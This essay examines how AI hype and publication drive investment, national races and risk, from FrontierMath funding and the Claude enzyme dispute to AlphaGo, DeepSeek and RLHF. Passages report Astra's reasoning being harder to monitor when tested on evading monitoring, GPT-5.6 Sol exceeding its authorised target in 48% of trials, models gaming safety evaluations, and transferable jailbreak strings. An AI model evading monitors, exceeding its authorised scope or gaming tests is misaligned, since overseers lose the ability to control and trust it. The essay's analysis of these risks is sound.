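OpenAI's o3 model, demonstrated in December 2024, scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reported the following month that OpenAI had paid for the development of the test, and that its makers had apparently been told not to reveal this until o3's launch. People needed to know about the funding to decide how much to trust the score, although the funding doesn't show that the score was wrong.

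### Who discovered the enzyme?

Three weeks after the Astra launch, there was a dispute over who deserved credit for an AI discovery. Anthropic had announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude model made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

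Around 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a regular series of repeats beside an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint that other scientists had not yet reviewed, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues concluded that language models can "initiate biological discoveries" by noticing such anomalies themselves.

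Anthropic acknowledged that nobody knew what the enzyme system did. On the same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Within a few sentences, he had gone from an unexplained pattern in viral DNA to predicting "profound progress in the near future" against ancient diseases.

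Other scientists disagreed about how much Claude had found. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing". In Infobae's *Claude halló un sistema enzimático parecido a CRISPR* (2026), Dimitri Perrin of Queensland University of Technology objected that scientists already knew about the central enzyme, and that the only new part was the suggestion that it belonged to a larger system. The microbiologist Kevin Blake saw nothing to suggest a rival to CRISPR. Amodei himself mentioned that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

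The more damaging objection was about whether Claude had made the finding on its own. In the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, a University of Copenhagen scientist said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Claude's finding matched the team's work.

Anthropic's records of the search can show that an agent noticed the repeats in the DNA, but the records alone can't establish whether the model's training had prepared it to notice them. Anthropic ran the same search ten more times, and Claude never found the repeats again. This is slight evidence that Claude hadn't learned the answer in advance, since a model that had might have found it more often. The failures also make Claude seem less reliable at making discoveries.

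The original account kept spreading after these doubts appeared. On 29 September, Smithsonian magazine published Bassi (2026), *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, whose summary called the work a "major advancement" because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

Whether Claude found the system unaided matters for forecasts of AI progress. If it did, that is some evidence that AI can begin research by itself, which might greatly speed up science, including AI research. If it drew on the Copenhagen team's work, that is evidence of a more modest ability to search large databases. Science News' *Have we entered a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery?* describes current systems as especially good at finding answers inside "a box that scientists define". Investors will probably spend more on AI if they expect it to begin research by itself than if they expect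 it only to search databases.

### Do published results move money?

Forlini notes that good scores can help companies win customers and recruit researchers. She also mentions that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027, which would give it another reason to appear ahead. But these incentives aren't evidence that investors respond to good scores.

The best evidence that a research paper has led to a large investment comes from Microsoft. In June 2019, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead in training AI models. Google had published the language model BERT the previous autumn. Even with the design available, Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy because its computing systems weren't good enough. A month after the email, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had no commercial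 product at the time. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

This is close to a documented case of a paper leading to an investment. Microsoft read Google's publication, tried to copy the work and found that it was behind Google. But Scott also wrote about how good Google's products were becoming, so the paper wasn't his only reason for concern. The episode also didn't depend on hype, since he had tested Google's claims and found them true.

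Much more money followed ChatGPT. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* put private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. The number of newly funded generative AI companies rose from 56 to 99, while private investment in AI as a whole fell. OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, so the timing suggests that the product, rather than the paper, persuaded investors.

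Publications played some part in the investment in new AI companies. A new company needs money and a way to build something, and years of published research supplied the methods. The investment figures can't separate these contributions. They also include a few enormous deals, and most newly funded companies don't try to build frontier models.

Markets have reacted sharply to a more open release as well. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Much of the discussion concerned DeepSeek's claim that the final training of an earlier model, V3, had cost only about $5.6 million. The company had published that figure in December, but Nvidia's shares did not fall sharply until DeepSeek had drawn wide attention.

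By then DeepSeek had released R1's method, its weights and a popular free app, so nobody can attribute the fall in share price to the paper alone. A published result can also lead investors to pull money out of a company they think it threatens, though a lower share price doesn't necessarily mean less spending on AI.

### What hype does to catastrophic risk

Extra money buys computing power, which brings new capabilities sooner. How the money affects safety depends partly on who receives it. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about the danger of adding competitors, hype that creates new frontier developers is worse than hype that makes existing ones richer. Some of the effect is also hard to reverse, because if investors lose interest after a company has built a data centre, another developer can still use the chips.

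Hype may also persuade people to put AI in charge of something important before it is ready. A manager at an electricity company might read Astra's 99.9% as a measure of reliability, when it measures success in games with fixed rules. The manager would also need to know which harness produced the score, because OpenAI tested what The Next Web calls "an assembled system" but sells a model. A mistake in most businesses would be expensive rather than catastrophic. The danger is greater in military command or control of a power grid, where one error can spread quickly and people may have little time to intervene. This is plausible, but the reports on Astra don't show that a score led anyone to put AI in charge too early.

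Hype can lead safety researchers and officials to work on the wrong problems. Much of the argument over Astra was about whether it was AGI, which depends largely on the definition. It is more useful to investigate OpenAI's finding that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked it to evade monitoring. Fried reported considerable discussion of that problem, so the AGI debate had not kept people from discussing it.

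Good safety results can mislead people in the same way. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. A model can pass one test and still fail in situations it didn't cover, but a funder might take the 0% as proof that the problem was solved and move money elsewhere.

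Failed predictions can also make people ignore later warnings. There is good evidence of this from tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Residents could learn from repeated local warnings, but an AI catastrophe might have no earlier cases to learn from.

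The credibility problem is worse when the same person makes both the promises and the warnings. Infobae reports that Amodei posted about the enzyme minutes before he addressed the Security Council on the dangers of the AI race. If the enzyme turns out to be useless, some listeners may trust his warning less, even though the two claims rest on different evidence.

### When expectations collapse

Hype can eventually slow a technology down. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six grammar rules. One of the project's leaders, Léon Dostert, predicted that machine translation might be practical in important fields within three to five years. American agencies funded research for another decade. In 1966, a committee they had asked to review the field reported that machines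 were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding disappeared.

On this view, exaggerated claims about AI today might give safety work more time later. Relying on this would be risky. The translation programs really were poor, whereas Astra's measured improvement was large even on the less flattering test. If funding collapsed, safety researchers could also lose theirs first, since their work brings in less revenue. Developers would still have their chips and the published methods. A company close to bankruptcy might release a system it would otherwise have tested for longer.

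### Is talk of extinction hype too?

Some critics think that warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for the work of critics who accept a company's boasts and merely turn them into fears. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made a related complaint in 2023 about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They agreed with some of its proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also thought that talk of imagined machine minds was distracting people from harms that companies were already causing.

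Such warnings can be true even when they benefit developers, and people with no AI product to sell have given them too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, is very sceptical of the industry's claims but still worries about what it is building. He told Science News that much of the talk about AI transforming science was "just marketing". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) denied that the ARC-AGI-3 result proved AGI, and complained that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. But he also called the model impressive and wrote, "I doubt the world is ready."

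Large measured gains make it harder to dismiss the industry's claims as invention. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* argues that Astra's capabilities are "not marketing alone", since an independent foundation runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. But the gains were uneven. On a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor 60.9 in OpenAI's own table. A writer could cite ARC-AGI-3 to claim astonishing progress, or the index to claim none.

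Neither result is much evidence about extinction. The argument for that risk depends on whether people could control a far more capable system, which a game score doesn't measure. A warning is more convincing when the company giving it gives something up. Live Science reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which presumably meant losing revenue. That is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, though it isn't conclusive, because withholding a model can also attract attention to it.

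## Effects on governments, concentration of power and shared flaws

Government officials follow AI results too, and they may care less about what a system can do than about which country built it. If a foreign result makes them think a rival is getting stronger, they may spend more on AI, drop rules that slow their own companies, or try to hold the rival back. The rival may then see those measures as proof that a race has begun.

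### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

The best-known example involves AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top player. On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017), citing the New York Times, reported that the Go defeats had given China "a Sputnik moment".

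That claim came from very few people. Quartz noted that the Times had spoken to two professors who had advised China on AI but did not name them. The investor Kai-Fu Lee then popularised the phrase in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), using it for Ke Jie's defeat. TVO's *China*, another extract from the book, stresses that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last game. But Lee qualified the comparison, writing in a passage that de Seta quotes that the excitement after the 2016 match "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik".

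Two months is also very little time for a government to write a national strategy, and Chinese officials had in fact started much earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | State Council issues "Internet Plus" guidance on digital industry |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Ministries issue a three-year AI plan under that guidance |
| September 2016 | Chinese Academy of Engineering gathers experts to plan AI strategy to 2030 |
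| February 2017 | Government adds "AI 2.0" to its list of science megaprojects |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | State Council publishes the national AI plan |

The three-year plan, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*, aimed to create an AI market on the scale of 100 billion yuan by 2018. According to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), the science ministry had commissioned the academy's strategy by 1 September 2016, and its target year was 2030, the same as the final plan's. That December, *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) proposed five themes for Chinese research, including crowd intelligence and hybrids of human and machine intelligence. All five reappear in the 2017 plan.

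*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the July plan. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily before the government set its targets.

So Ke Jie's defeat can't have prompted the plan, although Lee Sedol's may have made it more urgent. Ding describes Lee's 2016 match as a turning point in China's view of AI, and Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* quotes him saying that Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped afterwards. The academy was at work within six months. But the "Internet Plus" guidance came before either match, and nobody knows how quickly officials would have acted without AlphaGo. The link is clearer in South Korea, where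 the government announced a trillion won for AI research two days after the final game of Lee's match.

AlphaGo also shows that governments can react differently to a paper than to a demonstration. DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in *Nature* in January 2016, along with the news that it had beaten the European champion, but the alarm followed the match in March. More than 280 million people in China watched that match, and officials could be impressed by it without understanding the method.

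Foreign readers could misjudge the Chinese plan in turn. Axios called it a declaration of war in a headline. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers described it as less focused, more like a wish list than a moonshot, with some passages included only to keep rival departments happy. He thought its drafters cared mostly about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. Elsa Kania, another contributor, put more weight on international competition and on the plan's provisions for sharing advances with the military. Both descriptions fit the text, but an American official who had read only the headline would have thought the plan more hostile than it was.

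### Washington after DeepSeek-R1

Eight years later, Americans made the same comparison about a Chinese result, DeepSeek's R1, which was released on 20 January 2025. Within a week the investor Marc Andreessen had called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January, the Nasdaq fell about 3% as Nvidia's shares plunged. That day President Donald Trump said that R1 should be "a wake-up call" for American industry, which needed to focus on competing to win. He also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases.

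Some members of Congress wanted to go further. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate American AI research and trade from China, and the leaders of a House committee on China called for tighter controls on Nvidia's H20 chip. The Trump administration restricted sales of that chip to China in April, but agreed in July to let them resume. R1 may have hardened American policy on chips, but not consistently.

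The alarm over R1 also can't have caused decisions made before it. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day DeepSeek released the model. The next day he announced Stargate, a private project to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, which the companies must have planned earlier. R1 gave a new argument to officials who already wanted to compete harder, and it probably made caution harder to defend, but there isn't good evidence that it changed the direction of policy.

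The reaction was due in large part to the publisher's nationality. OpenAI had announced a similar capability four months earlier without causing as much alarm in Washington. A researcher who estimates a paper's effect only from its technical content would miss this difference.

### When talk of a race helps to start one

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh examined this kind of language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of an actual race, such as developers neglecting safety or states fighting, from the dangers of talking about one. Such talk can make governments feel insecure and see any gain by another country as their own loss. It also discourages the slow discussion and cooperation that safe development requires. They urged researchers to describe AI in terms of shared benefits and to correct false claims about a race. Their argument is about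 what could happen, and they did not measure the effect of such talk on any government.

Whether talk can have this effect depends on the choice that governments face. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is closer to a trust dilemma, because a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) is so dangerous that each country would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

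The table gives one country's payoff from each choice. The prisoner's dilemma figures come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who stress that only their ranking matters. The trust dilemma figures are the same, except that the value of racing alone is reduced from 4 to 2 for illustration.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
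| Race, in the trust dilemma | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth one unit more whatever the rival does, so a country's beliefs about its rival don't affect which choice is better. In the trust dilemma, the better choice depends on how likely the country thinks its rival is to race. At 40%, holding back is worth 1.8 on average and racing 1.6. At 60%, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. An article that raised the estimate from 40% to 60% could therefore start a race that neither country wanted. Convincing evidence of restraint could prevent one, which is why Katzke and Futerman put their hopes in agreements that each side can verify.

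A warning about a race may be correct, and a country that wrongly trusts a rival gets the worst result in the table. But people who give such warnings often have something to gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that OpenAI has opposed restrictions on its use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in a race with China.

### Two forecasts of a national race

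In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and superintelligence soon after. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He wanted American laboratories to guard their algorithms and model weights far more closely, and expected the government to take charge of AGI development.

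Aschenbrenner answered the charge that he was encouraging a dangerous race by arguing that China would compete whatever Americans wrote, and that a treaty would be too easy to break when a lead of a few months could decide everything. He also thought a large lead would give the United States time to spend on safety near the end of the race. Bostrom gives the same reason for valuing a lead, but for a company rather than a country.

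Katzke and Futerman accept his military premise but argue that it undermines his conclusion. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate every other country, China and Russia have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by sabotage or even by force. Public advocacy gives them more reason. Katzke and Futerman cite an statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a Chinese planner could reasonably take as a threat. Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

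*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, tells a story in which an American company and a Chinese one race towards superintelligence, and China steals the American company's model weights. In one ending, the Americans keep racing and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down long enough to regain control of their systems, though the competition with China continues.

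Critics worry that such a vivid story makes the race look inevitable. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote in the scenario that they were trying to predict events, not recommend them. They did not endorse many of the choices in either ending, and they invited readers to write better endings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise say that the scenario predicts a race without endorsing it.

That answers a charge about intentions, but readers may still draw their own lessons. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States might pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The scenario's worst ending warns against that reasoning. But Vance could have held this view without reading *AI 2027*, since many American politicians already shared it.

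The influence of Aschenbrenner's essay is just as hard to establish. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that this way of thinking had not yet had much effect on American military and industrial policy. By July 2025 the government had put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. The order of events suggests the idea was spreading, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the essay was said to be influential in Washington, though they also doubt that a race to AGI had begun.

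### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have kept talking about AI even while they compete. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement a day later, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Within days of the summit, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

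Such a channel could let one government ask about an alarming result before reacting, which would help in a trust dilemma. But it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI or let either side check what the other is building. In Katzke and Futerman's analysis, an agreement to hold back depends on such checks.

### Who gains power from published methods

Publication affects the balance of power between AI developers as well as between countries. Bostrom argues that if openness puts more developers near the frontier, no single one can easily keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Secrecy could concentrate power, even in a democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rushed and secret national project would give the few people who controlled a superintelligence more power at home than elected institutions could check.

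Spreading power brings other dangers. Bostrom imagines that biotechnology makes it cheap to design a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection remains expensive. The more people who can make one, the more likely somebody is to release it, whether by accident, for blackmail or in a war. Fewer powerful actors might find it easier to agree on controls. Bostrom leans towards thinking that spreading power increases existential risk more than it reduces it. The answer depends partly on whether advanced technology favours attack over defence, and partly on who would hold the power if it stayed concentrated.

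Governments might also take over AI projects, and publication can make this easier or harder. If companies publish what their systems can do, officials can see when and where to step in. Publishing methods spreads the work across many organisations and countries, which makes it harder for a government to seize. Bostrom says that whether a takeover would be good or bad depends on who would otherwise be in charge.

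When algorithms are shared, computing power matters more. Rich companies and governments can buy chips, so Bostrom expects influence over advanced AI to follow existing wealth and power more closely. The effect reverses if hardware is plentiful and progress is limited by missing ideas, a case he also models. Today's developers have very different computing budgets, which suggests that hardware is the tighter limit for now, though a big gain in efficiency could change that.

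Even if publication favours whoever owns the most chips, it is hard to say whether that is good. Bostrom points out that some people would rather see existing governments and elites in control than a laboratory that happened to make the right discovery. But existing powers can abuse AI too. Countries may also compete over chips instead of ideas. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that China's latest five-year plan, which runs to 2030, is the first since the United States and its partners restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. Published algorithms make those restrictions more important, because hardware is then one of the few advantages a government can still deny its rival.

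### Many developers, one design

Some people hope that if one of many competing AI systems escaped control, the others could help contain it. Bostrom thinks this is a weak argument for openness, because developers who share code and methods may build systems with the same control flaw. The systems that were supposed to contain the first failure might then fail in the same circumstances. He adds that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet.

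Adversarial prompts show how a weakness in one system can carry over to others, though not equally. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that made open models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models they could not inspect. The strings worked about 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. These systems are now old, and an unwanted answer is a much smaller failure than an AI escaping control.

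Openness increases the number of developers, which should make AI systems more varied, but it also encourages developers to copy one another's designs. Bostrom calls the net effect on diversity ambiguous. Keeping development in one company might not help either. The company could make sure that its systems were evenly matched, but they would probably resemble each other even more than those of separate companies. How alike systems become also depends on what developers publish. Developers working from a paper choose their own data and code, whereas released weights let thousands of users run exact copies of a model with the same flaw.

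A shared design also gives many people a reason to look for its flaws. Bostrom suggests that outsiders may be particularly useful for safety, because a company can more easily fool itself about whether its system is safe than about whether it works. Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL, illustrates both the risk and the benefit of a shared design. It went unnoticed for about two years, until 2014, and affected roughly half a million websites. Once researchers found it, one published fix worked for every site, though each had to install it. An AI developer can't count on a similar fix, since it may not know how to remove a flaw from a trained model and can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

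### Fear for the nuclear deterrent

Many nuclear-armed states count on their submarines to survive a first strike because submarines are hard to find. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used AI that tracks these submarines as an example of structural risk, but cautioned that it remained to be seen how plausible the scenario was.

A publication could cause the fear well before anyone built a tracking system. Suppose a university publishes a method for picking out faint signals in noisy recordings, and shows that the method can follow a quiet vessel across a stretch of ocean. Britain normally keeps one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so its planners would have to ask whether a rival could use the method to find it. They couldn't easily check whether the rival was secretly working on such a system, and they couldn't wait to find out, because a new class of submarine takes decades to design and build.

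The planners might respond by asking for more submarines or warheads, which could prompt the rival to do the same. A state that felt more exposed might prepare to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing a 2018 study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn for the research organisation RAND, note that the mere impression that an adversary can find a state's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence.

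There are reasons to doubt that one paper could have such a large effect. Following a vessel in a trial is much easier than following every submarine in an ocean, and an attacker would have to destroy all of them before any could fire. Publication spreads fear, but it also gives the threatened state time to change its patrols or build decoys. If the rival had made the same discovery in secret, the state would have had no reason to prepare and might have learned of its weakness during a crisis.

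Announcements about superintelligence could have a similar effect on a larger scale. Under Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, a state that feared losing its deterrent would have to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the rival finished the system. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited strike to try to avoid nuclear retaliation. But a small lead may not be enough to disarm a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an AI might give its owner decisive power only over rivals many steps behind.

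If they are right, publishing AI methods could help the weaker state keep up, making a pre-emptive attack less likely. But it would also shorten the lead that a careful developer needs in order to pause, so reducing the danger of war this way might increase the danger of losing control of AI.

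## When safety research and capability evaluations add to the race

Researchers can speed up a race by publishing work meant to make AI safer. A technique that gets a chatbot to follow instructions also makes the chatbot easier to sell. Developers can train their models to pass a published test for dangerous behaviour. And when an evaluator reports that a model can break into computer networks, other developers and intelligence agencies learn that such a model is possible.

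### Safety work that improves the product

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika discussed this problem in 2022 as "capabilities externalities", which are advances in general AI capability that researchers produce as a side effect of safety research. They wanted researchers to judge a project by how much it improves safety relative to general capabilities such as reasoning and planning. A larger model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, but only because it is better at nearly everything. A tool that detects when a model is lying, without making the model more skilled, improves safety relative to general capabilities.

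This standard is hard to apply when a technique's safety benefit is also its selling point, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would score well. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, wanted it to be a basis for harder safety methods, in which AI systems would help people judge work they could not check alone. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

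### Did human feedback hasten the race?

Christiano defended his work in a 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, together adding about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities.

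Christiano gave most of the credit to the product's design. ChatGPT was built for conversation and easy to try, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected training on well-written example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Two of OpenAI's earlier models allow a partial test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers reviewers rated highest, and used full RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had tried several times to get convincing dialogue out of the older model, and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. The two davinci models may have differed in their underlying training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate RLHF.

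Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for its hostility to users. He believed Microsoft had trained it with the next best technique after RLHF, and judged the result "economically unviable". That would be good evidence that RLHF mattered commercially, but his account of the training relied on another commenter's guess.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than about its cause. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have increased investment by that much, and estimated that this would bring AGI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought that investment attracted by ChatGPT did three to five times as much to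 advance AGI as ordinary AI investment. If the effect grows in proportion, AGI would arrive three to ten weeks sooner, though all these figures are guesses.

A few weeks would make little difference to the world's total preparation time. Christiano suggested that the number of people entering the field might matter more than the date, and Habryka saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race drastically. Extra competitors often raise the risk in the race models, which supports their concern. Google's "code red" is good evidence that ChatGPT changed a competitor's behaviour, though it doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF.

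Christiano believed the safety gains were substantial. Researchers could build a basic solution, see how it failed and work on the failures, for example by studying models that learn to mislead the people rating them. Several more ambitious proposals use the same methods, including one in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realized what it could do. A commenter objected that people could use the extra time to agree not to rush.

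Much of the dispute depends on what would have happened without safety researchers. Christiano argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Another commenter replied that the safety researchers' work would then have had no net effect. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. His answer applies to the harm as well, because developers also got the technique sooner. The early start was worthwhile only if it helped safety researchers more than it added to the race.

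### Publishing what happens inside a network

Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of neural networks to explain their behavior. This might help people detect when a model is deceiving its users, but it might also help engineers design a better model. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led Apollo Research, discussed with Lawrence Chan how much of this work researchers should publish. They thought it could advance capabilities by leading directly to a better design, giving other researchers ideas, or helping engineers test changes faster.

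They found little sign of harm so far. Two papers on capabilities had cited Anthropic's research on "induction heads" as a main motivation. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. H3, an alternative to the standard transformer that worried safety researchers at the time, drew on this work. Transformers still dominate, so the damage from that case looks small.

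Hobbhahn and Chan didn't find this record very reassuring. Interpretability may have done little for capabilities because it was not yet good enough to do much for anything, including safety. One researcher they consulted thought that detecting deception might require enough understanding to write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand, and expected such knowledge to bring large gains in capability. A few findings probably account for most of the effect on capabilities, so a researcher who has published five minor results without incident has learned little about the danger of publishing a major one.

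Other researchers disagreed about secrecy. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wanted a large and open field and feared that worrying about indirect harms would paralyse newcomers. He thought the choice of what to study mattered more than the choice of what to publish. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods make a network easier to understand but somewhat reduce its performance, which strengthens the case for publishing them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, preferred a community that shared its research internally and promised not to use it to advance capabilities.

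Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case. Researchers would first send a finding with high potential for capabilities to a few people they trust, and would publish low-risk work widely. Sharing privately first makes sense for rare, fundamental discoveries, because a researcher can always publish later but can't take a paper back. Doing so for every project would deprive newcomers of the papers they need to learn the field, even though most projects are unlikely to cause harm.

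### The hazards of testing for danger

Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities so that developers or regulators can act before anyone gets hurt. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) strongly recommended such tests but listed ways that running them or reporting the results could backfire.

A result can show that a new weapon is possible and so attract money to weapons programmes. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the atomic bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s was, by one account, that it could work. Test materials can also help other people build dangerous systems. Developers can train a model on the questions, or copy the prompts and extra training that an evaluator used to bring out hidden abilities. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved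 its performance. Some evaluators train a model to be dangerous so that they can study it, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to experiments that make viruses more harmful.

Shevlane and colleagues' second concern is competition. Rivals may learn about a developer's next product from results shared before its launch, and rush their own. Dangerous abilities also tend to rise with general ability, so a developer that reads a competitor's safety results may learn that it is falling behind and cut safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues cite the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, but it only partly supports them, because public information is more dangerous than private information in that model only when races are highly decisive.

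In a later model, the hazard comes from sharing too little. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative calculation, three competing developers pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead by working faster. A competitor that reads a safety report, however, learns that it is behind without gaining the means to catch up.

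Evaluations can also become targets. If a developer trains a model to pass a published test, or test questions get into the training data by accident, the score no longer measures safety. Shevlane and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars passed emissions tests they would have failed on the road. Developers who never train on a test can still cause a weaker version of the problem if they keep changing their methods until a model passes, because they may select models that are good at hiding their faults. Keeping some tests private helps prevent direct training on them, but does less to prevent this slower selection.

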